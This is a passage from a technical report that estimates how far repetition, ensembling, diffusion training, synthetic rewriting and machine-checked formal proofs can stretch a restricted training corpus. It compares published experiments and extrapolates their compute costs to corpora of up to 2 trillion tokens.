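Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) describes a contest in which entrants train a language model on a fixed 100 million tokens. They can use much more compute than in speedrun contests, where the goal is to train a small model as fast as possible. The tracks range from 15 minutes on eight graphics processors to almost no limit. Within a few weeks, an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, with 18 billion parameters in total, matched the performance that a standard baseline would need a billion tokens to reach. This tenfold saving in data is not directly comparable with Kim and colleagues' fivefold saving, because each figure depends on how well the team tuned its baseline.

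Other work has made these methods more practical. Kim and colleagues' search for the best settings takes many full training runs, which isn't feasible at frontier scale. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, predict the settings from smaller runs instead. On 100 million tokens, their recipe lowered perplexity by 14% compared with earlier recipes, and the predictions held at up to 12 times the compute of the runs they came from. To reduce the compute an ensemble needs, *q0* (2026) describes a way to produce many different models over hundreds of passes without training each from scratch, and gives the more useful ones more weight in the average.

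### How diffusion models reuse text

An ordinary language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so every pass over a text repeats the same exercises. A diffusion language model learns to fill in gaps. For each text, the training program draws a number $r$ between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability $r$. The model then predicts the hidden tokens from the visible ones on both sides. Its loss is

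$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{r}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})\right]$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the text with gaps, $M$ is the set of hidden positions and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random choices of what to hide. To write something new, the model starts with every position hidden and fills them in over several steps.

Hiding different tokens on each pass gives the model a new prediction task from the same text. A text of $L$ tokens has $2^L$ possible patterns of hidden tokens, over a million for 20 tokens, but only $L$ beginnings from which an ordinary model can predict the next token. Training this way is slower because the model learns only from the hidden tokens on each pass and has to learn to predict in every direction.

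Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 ordinary (autoregressive) models on 25 to 100 million tokens of web text. With 100 million tokens, the best ordinary model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes with no sign of overfitting. They also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for effective data. The constant $R^*$, which sets how slowly repeated data loses its value, was about 494 for diffusion models and 31 for ordinary ones. With these values, the formula treats 100 passes over a corpus as equivalent to one pass over about 91 times as much new data for a diffusion model, but only 31 times as much for an ordinary one.

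Much of the benefit seems to come from predicting text in random order. When Prabhudesai and colleagues trained ordinary models to predict the same texts in 16 different orders, the loss came close to that of the diffusion models.

### Larger diffusion tests

In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on 0.5 to 96 billion unique tokens, with each run processing 96 billion in total. A diffusion model with 0.5 billion unique tokens did about as well as an ordinary model with 1.5 billion. With more unique data than that, the diffusion models didn't overtake the ordinary ones before training ended.

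Ni and colleagues' largest repeated-data test is the most relevant to a restricted corpus, because it used only code. They trained a diffusion model and an ordinary one, each with 1.7 billion parameters, for about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python. The diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on several programming tests and was still improving when training ended. They suggest that code suits diffusion because its parts don't depend on each other strictly from left to right. However, both models followed the same training schedule, and an ordinary model might have done better with fewer passes or stronger regularization.

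By one estimate, diffusion models need over 100 times as much training compute as ordinary models to reach their full potential. They also take more compute to run. If they use one step per token, they need 16 times as much compute as ordinary models to write 16 tokens and 4,700 times as much to write 4,096 tokens. Using fewer steps reduces the compute needed, and processors can do much of the work in parallel.

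Two formulas give conflicting predictions for diffusion models trained on a trillion unique tokens. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that the compute at which diffusion overtakes ordinary training grows as $U^{2.174}$, where $U$ is the number of unique tokens. For a trillion tokens, this gives about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, over 40 times the largest known training run. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), also called the Quokka scaling study, fits a different formula to over 23,000 runs. It predicts that the best diffusion model for a trillion tokens has only 3.7 billion parameters and trains for 1,842 passes, using $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If both formulas were right, the diffusion model would start to overfit long before it overtook an ordinary one.

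Both predictions extrapolate far beyond the data they are based on. The Quokka formula tends to give too many passes and too small a model, as its developers acknowledge. Prabhudesai and colleagues' formula may underestimate diffusion models. For 10 billion tokens it puts the crossover near $10^{24}$ FLOP, but the diffusion model in the Python test was already ahead at $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the formula predicts loss and the Python test measured success on programming problems.

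### Ordinary models with better regularization

Most of these comparisons gave the ordinary models the standard weight decay of 0.1, which Kim and colleagues found far too weak for repeated data. Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, tested stronger regularization, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens of mixed text, including code and mathematics:

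| Model | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 46.8% |
| Ordinary, with random input tokens hidden | 48.0% |
| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Ordinary, weight decay 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Ordinary, 10% dropout | 51.3% |

Gao and colleagues found that hiding random input tokens gave an ordinary model nearly all the benefit of diffusion, and that stronger weight decay or dropout gave more. Prabhudesai and colleagues and Ni and colleagues also tried hiding tokens and dropout, but their ordinary models didn't catch up with diffusion. The placement of dropout may explain part of the disagreement. Prabhudesai and colleagues used it in the attention layers, where Gao and colleagues also found little benefit on benchmarks, while Gao and colleagues' gains came from using it in the other main layers. Their diffusion model might also have moved ahead with more passes over the data.

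Diffusion therefore looks promising for small corpora, but its advantage over a well-regularized ordinary model is unproven. Dropout and stronger weight decay are the safer choice for now, because they add little compute to training and none to running the model.

### What these methods would cost on 2 trillion tokens

Kim and colleagues found that if the number of parameters per unique token stays the same, the best number of passes stays near 16 as the corpus grows. Training compute then grows with the square of the corpus's size, as it does for a single compute-optimal pass. One can therefore express each run's compute as a multiple of such a pass and apply the same multiple to 2 trillion tokens. The figure for Kim and colleagues' ensemble assumes 16 passes per model, while the figure for Q Labs counts only one and is therefore a minimum.

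| Run | Unique tokens | Multiple of one compute-optimal pass | Same multiple for 2 trillion tokens (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, dropout | 3 billion | 480 | $6 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Ni and colleagues, diffusion on Python | 10 billion | 510 | $6 \times 10^{26}$ |
| Q Labs, ensemble | 100 million | At least 3,600 | At least $4 \times 10^{27}$ |
| Kim and colleagues, best ensemble | 200 million | 11,000 | $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ |
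| Prabhudesai and colleagues, largest diffusion model | 500 million | 12,000 | $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ |

The first two runs would need slightly more compute than Grok 4 used, and Kim and colleagues' ensemble would need about 26 times as much as Grok 4. If frontier compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow 26-fold in about two years, so these methods may become feasible for a large corpus fairly soon. Until then, a developer with 2 trillion tokens has too little compute per token to get most of the benefit.

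Nobody has shown that the savings persist at that scale, since even the Python corpus was 200 times smaller. Kim and colleagues' curves imply a roughly constant saving as data grows, because the loss falls at nearly the same rate for each recipe and approaches nearly the same floor. But those curves were fitted to corpora of at most 1.6 billion tokens, and the estimated floors range from 1.89 to 1.96. At 2 trillion tokens, the usual recipe's loss would be only about 0.2 above its floor, so an error of 0.07 in the estimated floor could change the estimated saving by a factor of three or more.

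The method suits smaller corpora better. Training Kim and colleagues' best ensemble on the 88 billion tokens of openly licensed papers would take about $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 took. If the 3.75-fold saving held, those papers would be as useful as about 330 billion tokens under the usual recipe. That would be a large gain for a developer who has to respect copyright, but 330 billion is still less than a third of the 1.1 trillion tokens in the full research literature.

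Training quickly on a large corpus could also mean learning less from each token. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports that smaller batches work better when data repeats, probably because the noisier updates discourage overfitting, but developers normally use large batches so that many processors can share the work. Ensembles reduce this conflict because each member can train on its own group of processors.

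## Whether synthetic text can enlarge a restricted corpus

A model can rewrite a corpus into hundreds of times its volume, but the synthetic text is much less useful for training than the same amount of new human writing. When the generator was trained almost entirely on that corpus, synthetic text seems to help about as much as enlarging the corpus by 20% to 100%, beyond the gain from repeating it. Some researchers report larger gains, but their generators had been trained on general text.

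### Rephrasing, expansion and free generation

Suppose that a page of a chemistry paper reports two measurements. At 300°C, a catalyst still had 90% of its activity after 50 hours. At 400°C, it lost half its activity in 10 hours because its metal particles clumped together. A generator can turn this page into training text in three ways:

1. Rephrasing keeps the content and changes the wording or format. For example, the generator might write that clumping of the metal particles halved the catalyst's activity within 10 hours at 400°C.
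2. Expansion works out what the page implies. The generator might ask how long the catalyst would take to lose half its activity at 300°C, then solve the problem. If the catalyst loses the same fraction of its remaining activity every hour, the answer is about 330 hours. The generator might also connect the page to another paper on how to stop particles from clumping.
3. Free generation starts from a prompt, such as a request for a textbook chapter on why catalysts wear out. The chapter might discuss sulfur poisoning, which isn't on the page and comes from whatever the generator learned earlier.

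None of these methods can reveal how the catalyst behaves in damp gas if nobody has measured it. The generator could produce a number, but it would be a guess. Expansion can produce new statements, such as the 330-hour figure, but they follow from the page and from what the generator has already learned.

### Why text without new facts can help

Synthetic text can help a model even if it adds no facts to the original corpus, because language models don't learn everything that a text implies. For example, a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer that B is A, so writing out the second statement can help.

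*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) expanded 265 articles and short books from 1.3 million tokens to 455 million, about 350 times the original amount. Its method, EntiGraph, prompts GPT-4 to list the people, places and concepts in a document, then to describe how pairs and triples of them are related. For a linear algebra textbook, GPT-4 might explain how vectors relate to linear spaces.

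They then continued training Llama 3 8B on the new text. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the documents, which it couldn't consult, rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the original documents alone made the model slightly worse. Training on rephrased documents helped, but accuracy rose more slowly as the amount of text increased than it did with EntiGraph.

Yang, Band and colleagues explain the gain with a simple model. They treat the source as a network of entities, with a link wherever the text states a relation. If the text links A to B and B to C, a model trained on it learns those two links but not the one from A to C. The generator can follow the path and write out the missing link. The share of all pairs that the trained model knows then grows as

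$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $t$ is the number of synthetic documents and $p$ is the share of pairs that the source links directly. Some missing links are easier to fill in than others, so the formula groups them by difficulty. Group $k$ contains a share $\mu(k)$ of the missing links, and each new document has a chance $a_k$ of supplying any given link in that group. Accuracy rises quickly while the generator supplies the easy links, then rises more slowly and levels off.

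The constant $C$ is the largest share of the pairs that the trained model can learn, and it depends only on the source. In the simplest version, where the links are random, $C$ is about 0.63 for a large network if each entity links to two others on average. The model then never learns more than about 63% of the pairs, however much text the generator writes.

### Rephrasing levels off sooner than expansion

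Rephrased text is easy to produce in bulk. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion tokens that a model wrote by rephrasing web pages. It is harder to tell how much human text such a dataset can replace.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, measured this with the same setup as their earlier work, a 300-million-parameter model and 200 million tokens of web text. Trained on the originals alone, the model reached a best loss of 3.55. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each document up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article, and trained on a mixture of originals and rewrites. The loss fell to 3.41. Training on originals alone would need 1.48 times as much original text to match that. At 32 rewrites per document, the rewrites contained about 18 times as many tokens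 as the originals, and the loss had almost stopped falling.

Joining all the rewrites of a document into one long text, with the original at the end, raised the saving from 1.48 to 1.64. The saving was larger still when the generator explained how each part of a document follows from what comes before it and the team inserted these explanations into the original. With 32 explanations per document, the saving was 1.80 and showed less sign of leveling off. All three methods also lowered the estimated loss limit for ensembles by at least 0.12, so a developer could combine synthetic text with ensembling.

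Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, applied expansion to mathematics with a system called SynthLLM. It writes questions at three levels:

- At the first level, it extracts the questions already in a document and writes similar ones.
- At the second, it lists the document's concepts and writes questions that combine a few of them.
- At the third, it combines concepts from different documents, using a network that links concepts when they occur in the same document.

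When the team limited the system to 2,000 documents, the second and third levels kept improving the trained model up to 150 questions per document. Rephrasing the questions already in the documents stopped helping at far fewer questions per document.

From about 520,000 mathematical documents, SynthLLM produced 7.4 million questions with answers, or 4.5 billion tokens. The team used them to fine-tune Llama models that had already finished pretraining, and fitted the error rate on MATH, a set of competition problems, with

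$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $D$ is the number of synthetic tokens and $D_l$ represents what the model had already learned about mathematics. The table shows the accuracy they measured at 4.5 billion tokens and what the formula predicts beyond that.

| Model | 4.5 billion tokens (measured) | 300 billion | 1 trillion | 4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.0% | 80.9% | 83.1% | 84.4% |
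| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3% | 81.6% | 82.6% | 83.2% |

Qin and colleagues conclude that gains diminish after about 300 billion tokens, which is 67 times the size of their largest experiment. Their predictions beyond that experiment look doubtful, because in them the 3-billion-parameter model overtakes the larger one. The plateau also applies to only one test, given to models that had already been trained on general text, so it is little evidence of how far synthetic text could enlarge a corpus for training from scratch.

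### Two larger reported gains

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached a given loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text on its own was no faster than web text. Textbook-style text, which a model generated from keywords and outlines, did notably worse on its own.

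These experiments always used fresh web text, so the five- to tenfold speedup shows how quickly a model learns, not how much rewriting enlarges a limited corpus. The web pages were also unfiltered, and rewriting them in clear English cleans them up. Research papers and filtered code have less to gain from cleaning.

In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, Yu and Xiong (2026) studied training on a limited corpus. Their system, SynPro, rephrases documents and also turns them into questions, comparisons and explanations. They used reinforcement learning to train its generators to write well, stay faithful to the source and target what the model being pretrained hasn't yet learned. By their measure, using SynPro was worth 3.4 to 8.6 times as much fresh text as simply repeating the corpus.

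This probably overstates the value of the synthetic text, because they measured it by accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests, and many of the synthetic documents were questions with answers. Their 2-billion-parameter model scored 47.3% on a test of commonsense questions, compared with 41.7% for a model trained on fresh text throughout. But on HellaSwag, where a model has to choose the best continuation of a passage, it scored 53.9% and the model trained on fresh text scored 56.5%. The synthetic text seems to have taught the model more about answering questions than about predicting ordinary text.

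The comparison with repetition didn't use equal compute either. In the main experiment with a 400-million-parameter model, Yu and Xiong stopped repeating the corpus after 10.9 billion tokens, when the model was no longer improving, but trained with SynPro for 48 billion tokens.

### Knowledge from outside the corpus

All the generators described so far had learned from general text, so they may have added knowledge that a restricted corpus leaves out. For *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues trained one model on educational web pages and another only on rewrites of such pages by SmolLM2, a small language model. The first model's loss on code was 1.04 bits per byte and the second's was 0.53, although the prompts for the rewrites didn't ask for code. SmolLM2 had trained on large code and mathematics datasets, and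 its rewrites most likely passed on some of that knowledge. A general model that rewrote physics papers could likewise add knowledge about people.

Some evidence suggests that the gains don't come only from the generator's knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that a larger student gained more from the same generator than a smaller one, although the larger student had less to learn from it. The EntiGraph model scored 56.2%, compared with 51.3% for GPT-4 without access to the documents, so some of what the EntiGraph model learned must have come from the documents. These results suggest that expansion and rephrasing help in themselves, but they don't separate that benefit from the generator's contribution. Rewarding faithfulness to the source reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. SynPro's reformatted text was faithful 96% of the time, compared with 35% for the same generator before training,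 but a faithful summary can still reflect the way a general model explains things. For a restricted corpus, the most informative experiments are therefore those that use a generator trained only, or almost only, on that corpus.

### Generators that learn from the corpus they enlarge

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a generator in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*. They first pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on the corpus and identified pairs of related documents in the corpus. They then trained the model to write the second document of each pair when given the first. Finally, they used the model to write a new, related document for each document they gave it from the corpus. One of their examples of a related pair is a research paper and the code that implements it, so the method would suit a corpus of papers and code well.

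The method needs no instructions or examples from an outside model. The team used an outside model to measure how similar documents were, but not to write any text.

The first experiment limited the corpus to 10 billion tokens of web text and each training run to 200 billion tokens. The baseline model trained on the corpus 20 times. A second model trained once on 75 billion synthetic tokens and 12.5 times on the original corpus. A third trained on 200 billion fresh tokens. The second experiment was five times larger, but its third model had only 482 billion fresh tokens, so it trained on them about twice.

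| Corpus | Accuracy with repetition | Gain from synthetic text | Gain from fresh text | Share of fresh-text gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens | 47.66% | 2.32 points | 5.54 points | 42% |
| 50 billion tokens | 55.35% | 0.84 points | 1.73 points | 48% |

One can convert these shares into an approximate multiplier. The team notes that test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data, so 42% of the gain corresponds to 42% of the distance on a logarithmic scale. By Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, 20 passes are worth about 12 fresh ones, so fresh text had an advantage of $20/12$, and the synthetic text was worth

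$$\left(\frac{20}{12}\right)^{0.42} \approx 1.24$$

times as much data as repetition alone. If the model overfitted and 20 passes were worth only 5, the multiplier would be $4^{0.42} \approx 1.8$. The larger experiment gives almost the same range.

The perplexity results are less encouraging. With the 10-billion-token corpus, synthetic text gave about half the improvement of fresh text on two collections of ordinary prose. With 50 billion tokens, it gave about a sixth. The team also matched the runs by number of training tokens and didn't count the compute used to train the generator and produce the synthetic text.

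However, the generator improved with more data. It made factual errors in 15.1% of its documents when trained on 10 billion tokens and in 8.7% when trained on 50 billion. By comparison, 1.8% of real documents contained factual errors. A generator trained on trillions of tokens might make fewer errors still.

### Synthetic text and repetition at equal compute

Roberts and colleagues did count the compute used to write the text. To rewrite a document, the generator reads each token and writes a new one, which takes about four FLOP per parameter for each new token. Training on that token takes another six. If the generator and the trained model are the same size, a synthetic token therefore takes about 1.7 times as much compute as a repeated one.

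Their experiments on scarce data used a corpus of 5 billion tokens of educational web text. For each model size, they pretrained a generator of the same size on one pass over the corpus. A model trained this way can't follow instructions, so they also fine-tuned it on 7 million tokens of rewrites by GLM-5.2, a general model. This added a small amount of outside data, equal to 0.14% of the corpus. The generator then rewrote the corpus as mathematical explanations, lists of questions and answers, tables and tutorials.

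With enough compute for 24 passes over the corpus, their 3-billion-parameter models had these losses on a broad set of texts:

| Training text | Loss (bits per byte) |
|---|---|
| Originals only, at the end of training | 1.512 |
| Originals only, best saved version | 1.241 |
| Rewrites only | 1.264 |
| 29% originals, 71% rewrites | About 1.165 |

The best mixture corresponds to five passes over the originals and about 58 billion tokens of rewrites, nearly 12 times the size of the corpus. At all four model sizes, the best mixture beat the best run on originals alone, even when that run stopped before overfitting.

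The best share of synthetic text depends on how much compute a developer has. With enough for only three passes over the corpus, the 3-billion-parameter model did best with 13% rewrites. The first few repeats are nearly as useful as fresh text and take less compute than rewrites, so a developer with compute for only a few passes has little reason to generate text.

Roberts and colleagues don't report how much fresh text would have given the same loss, so their result can't be converted into a multiplier for corpus size. The baseline was also easy to beat, because the largest model had 0.6 parameters per unique token and overfitted after about three passes. They also found that rewrites helped less when the original web text was higher quality, which could limit gains on well-written papers.

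### Model collapse

A developer who trains a model on synthetic text could use that model to write more text for the next one. Yu and Xiong cite work by Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showing that rare kinds of text gradually disappear when this process is repeated, an effect called model collapse.

A simple case shows why keeping the original data matters. Suppose each model estimates only an average, from $n$ observations with variance $\sigma^2$. The first estimate has an error variance of $\sigma^2/n$. If each later model learns only from $n$ values generated by the previous one, every round adds another $\sigma^2/n$. After $t$ rounds the error variance is $t\sigma^2/n$, which grows without limit as $t$ increases.

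If each model instead learns from the original data and everything generated since, the newest batch makes up only $1/t$ of its data. The variance is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

so the errors stay bounded however many rounds there are. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) proved the same contrast for linear regression.

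Experiments on language models mostly agree. Yu and Xiong updated their generator several times during training. Their default, keeping all the earlier synthetic text, closed 79% of the accuracy gap between repetition and fresh text, compared with 57% when they kept only the newest. Kang and colleagues tested a single round and found no sign of collapse with rephrased text, but mixtures with textbook-style text showed some of the patterns the theory predicts.

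A developer can therefore avoid collapse by keeping the original corpus in the mixture and using synthetic text that stays close to it, as rephrasing and expansion do. Some variety may still be lost. Even SynPro's faithful rewrites were slightly more predictable than the originals, which could matter for rare programming languages or obscure branches of mathematics.

### How much synthetic text multiplies a corpus

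The table compares the experiments that give a multiplier. Each figure is the gain over training on the same corpus repeatedly.

| Experiment | What the generator learned from | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Yang, Zhang and colleagues | The corpus only | 1.2 to 1.8 (estimated above) |
| Kim and colleagues | General text | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Yu and Xiong | General text | 3.4 to 8.6 |

A reasonable range for a restricted corpus is 1.2 to 2. The lower end assumes that repetition works as well as Muennighoff and colleagues' formula predicts. The upper end allows for better methods of expansion, which have been tested less with generators of this kind. Yu and Xiong's figures depend too heavily on multiple-choice tests and an outside generator to justify a higher range.

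At that rate, the 88 billion tokens of openly licensed papers would be equivalent to 105 to 175 billion. This is not far beyond the 50 billion tokens of the largest bootstrapping experiment, though that experiment used web text and nobody has repeated it on papers or code.

The extrapolation is much longer for 2 trillion tokens of code and papers. Sixteen passes are equivalent to about 21 trillion fresh tokens by Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, and synthetic text would raise this to between 25 and 42 trillion. A compute-optimal run on that much fresh text would use about $2 \times 10^{26}$ to $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, and the top of that range is roughly the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The developer would need more compute than that to match such a run, because a model learns less from repeated and synthetic tokens than from fresh ones.

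## Formal proofs and data that machines can check

The main libraries of formal proofs hold only about 0.3 billion tokens, too few to train even a small language model. But a program can check new proofs, so developers can use compute to generate more. In 2026, AI systems wrote about six times as many lines of formal proof as people have put into these libraries. A small human corpus therefore matters least in mathematics, followed by code. It matters more in chemistry and biology, where a checker can't supply the facts.

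### Counting the human stock

*Growing Mathlib* (2025) lists 4.8 million lines for the Archive of Formal Proofs, which uses Isabelle, and 3.7 million for the library of Mizar, an older system. Lean's main library, mathlib, had 1.9 million lines in 2025, according to *FormaTheoria* (2026). It probably had fewer than 2.6 million in August 2026, since Anthropic describes a proof of 13 million lines as over five times the size of mathlib.

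Figures for Metamath and Rocq (formerly Coq) are less complete. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) reports 600,000 lines and 23,000 theorems in Metamath's largest library, and Rocq's Mathematical Components library has about 150,000 lines. But Huch (2025), in *Size of lean/mathlib*, lists eight systems that have libraries of over a million lines: Metamath, Rocq, Isabelle, Lean, Mizar, ACL2, HOL4 and PVS.

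The table converts lines to tokens by assuming 10 to 20 tokens per line. Ordinary code has about 10, but formal proofs may have more because common tokenizers split symbols such as ∀ into several pieces. Kripner and Straka (2026) added tokens for such symbols when they trained a prover in *NanoProof*.

| Library | Lines | Estimated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's mathlib | 1.9 to 2.6 million | 19 to 52 million |
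| Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs | 4.8 million | 48 to 96 million |
| Mizar | 3.7 million | 37 to 74 million |
| Metamath | Over 1 million | At least 10 to 20 million |
| Rocq | Over 1 million | At least 10 to 20 million |

ACL2, HOL4 and PVS each add at least a million lines, bringing the total to at least 15 million lines, or roughly 150 to 300 million tokens. Smaller projects would add to this. Kripner and Straka collected 64 million tokens of Lean code from GitHub, which is more than the estimate for mathlib.

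At 20 tokens per parameter, 0.3 billion tokens are enough for a model with 15 million parameters. Training it would take $2.7 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, which one A100 graphics processor at full speed could do in about a minute and a half. Training on the data four times would support about 60 million parameters, still fewer than the smallest model in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. Under the strictest definition of a restricted corpus, there is therefore far too little human-written text to train a capable system.

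Counting theorems gives the same impression. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* lists 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions. Kripner and Straka give slightly higher figures of 255,000 proofs and 124,000 definitions.

A developer can make the same proofs longer by writing out every logical step that Lean fills in automatically. Lean kernel arena's *Test "mathlib"* uses such an export, which has 112 million lines and takes up 5.9 GB, or about 1.8 billion tokens at 3.2 bytes per token. But the export contains no new theorems, and most of the added steps are routine.

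### One round of translation, search and training

Provers get more data by practicing. One of the proofs that NanoProof, Kripner and Straka's prover, found during training shows how a round works:

1. Translation. A model turns an ordinary problem, such as factoring $x^2 + 49$, into a formal statement. Here the statement is that $x^2 + 49 = (x + 7i)(x - 7i)$ for every complex number $x$.
2. Search. The prover suggests possible steps, and Lean runs each one and returns what remains to be proved. One useful step moves everything to the left side, so that the goal becomes $x^2 + 49 - (x + 7i)(x - 7i) = 0$. The next multiplies out the brackets, and a third finishes the arithmetic.
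3. Checking. Lean accepts the finished proof. The first version had 30 steps, but a program removed the ones it could do without and left three.
4. Training. Each remaining step becomes an example that pairs a goal with a step that worked and the distance to the end of the proof. The prover trains on these examples and then tries more statements.

Statements at the edge of the prover's ability are the useful ones, so NanoProof spends less time on statements it has proved several times in a row and on those it has never proved.

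Translation is the least reliable stage, because Lean can check that a proof is valid but not that a statement means the same as the original problem. This matters less for training, because a mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement, and a prover can learn from proving or disproving it. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, attempts both.

This process can produce far more formal mathematics than people have written. According to *AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaProof was trained on 80 million formal statements derived from about a million problems written in ordinary language. Silver and Sutton put the number of generated proofs at a hundred million, about 400 times the number in mathlib.

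A hundred million AlphaProof proofs contain roughly 5 to 14 billion tokens if they are about as long as those in Mathlib, which has five to seven lines for each definition or proof. That is 17 to 47 times as much formal text as people have written, but well below the 88 billion tokens of openly licensed papers. These tokens may be more useful than ordinary text because the system chose problems it could only just solve.

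The main requirement is compute. Kripner and Straka list 100,000 days on one Google chip for AlphaProof's translations and 80,000 for its practice. At the chip's peak speed, that comes to $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about two-thirds of Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4. The real number was probably much lower, since chips rarely run at peak speed. Still, AlphaProof shows that a developer who is short of text can make good use of a lot of compute.

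### What AlphaProof learned before it practiced

AlphaProof is also one of the closest tests of a restricted corpus. Its prover first trained on code and mathematical text. *AI for Mathematics* puts this stage at 300 billion tokens, followed by 300,000 examples of proof steps, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) similarly describes corpora of hundreds of billions of tokens. The prover is small, with 3 billion parameters according to both *AI for Mathematics* and *Formal Conjectures* (2026). (The lectures give 30 billion, which is probably a mistake.)

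Google DeepMind made dozens of passes over this text, which seems to contradict the evidence that repetition does harm after five to fifteen passes. The small size of the model explains most of the difference. With 3 billion parameters and 300 billion unique tokens, it had 0.01 parameters per unique token, a twentieth of the ratio in a compute-optimal run of four passes. For 50 passes at that ratio, Lovelace and colleagues' formula gives an overfitting penalty of only

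$$0.023 \times 49 \times 0.01 \approx 0.011$$

This is slightly less than the 0.014 it gives for four passes by a model of the usual proportions.

AlphaProof's success is therefore good evidence that a small model can go through technical text dozens of times, but not that a large one could. Even a single pass provided 100 tokens per parameter, five times the usual ratio, so the developers had enough data for a model of this size. For a model with 300 billion parameters, the same number of passes would have produced a penalty a hundred times larger.

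As far as these descriptions show, the prover also learned nothing directly from general text. The translator did, because Google DeepMind built it by fine-tuning Gemini, its general-purpose model. People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, taking up to three days on some, and failed on both combinatorics problems. While working on a problem, it made up variations and trained on the ones it could prove. This produces new data on the topic where the system needs it, which a fixed corpus cannot do.

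### The large Lean proofs of 2026

Until recently, formal proofs that AI systems wrote were mostly short answers to competition problems. In 2026, AI systems also began to translate large parts of modern mathematics into Lean:

| Subject | Date | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|
| A core theorem behind MIP* = RE, a result on quantum computing | June | 126,000 |
| Results toward the classification of finite simple groups | August | Over 994,000 |
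| Fermat's Last Theorem | August | 13 million |
| Classification of finite simple groups | October | 43.1 million |
| The Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry | November | 16 million |
| The Riemann hypothesis | November | 17 million |

The first two figures come from *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) and *FormaTheoria*. Axiom, a startup, formalized the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and Самойлова (2026) gives its length in *ИИ-агенты Axiom Math формализовали доказательство самой длинной теоремы в истории математики*. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes the company's second project, in which groups of AI agents translated about 7,500 pages. The mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude found a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the Lean code contains mathematics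 that was in no earlier corpus.

Together these projects contain about 90 million lines, or 0.9 to 1.8 billion tokens. Combined with the human libraries, they would be enough to train a compute-optimal model with roughly 60 to 105 million parameters. Even after a sixfold increase in a year, formal proofs remain a very small corpus for training a model from scratch.

Much of this code is also repetitive. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, about 2.5 million of the 13 million lines are boilerplate that programs generated, and the proof is not yet in a form mathlib would accept. Failed early attempts contributed about 7% of the remaining lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) links to a shortened version of the proof that appeared five days after the original. The projects probably overlap too, because several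 had to build the same algebraic geometry on top of mathlib.

Translating mathematics into Lean could still produce much more data. Each page of the Stacks Project became about 2,100 lines of Lean, or 21,000 to 43,000 tokens. If a printed page holds 700 to 1,000 tokens, translation made the text 20 to 60 times longer. At that rate, the 1 billion tokens of openly licensed mathematics papers in peS2o would become 20 to 60 billion tokens of Lean. The extra length comes from steps that authors leave out and results that they only cite. Spelling these out could help a model learn, but it adds few new ideas.

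Producing formal text this way is expensive. Claude wrote about 6 billion tokens in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem, and only 2% to 4% of them are in the final proof. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* calculates that this much output from a comparable public model would cost $300,000. At the same price and yield, two trillion tokens of finished Lean would cost $2 billion to $5 billion, and there may not be enough written mathematics to translate. A developer could also train on the discarded reasoning, but much of that is English from a general model, and Lean doesn't check it.

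### What a successful check guarantees

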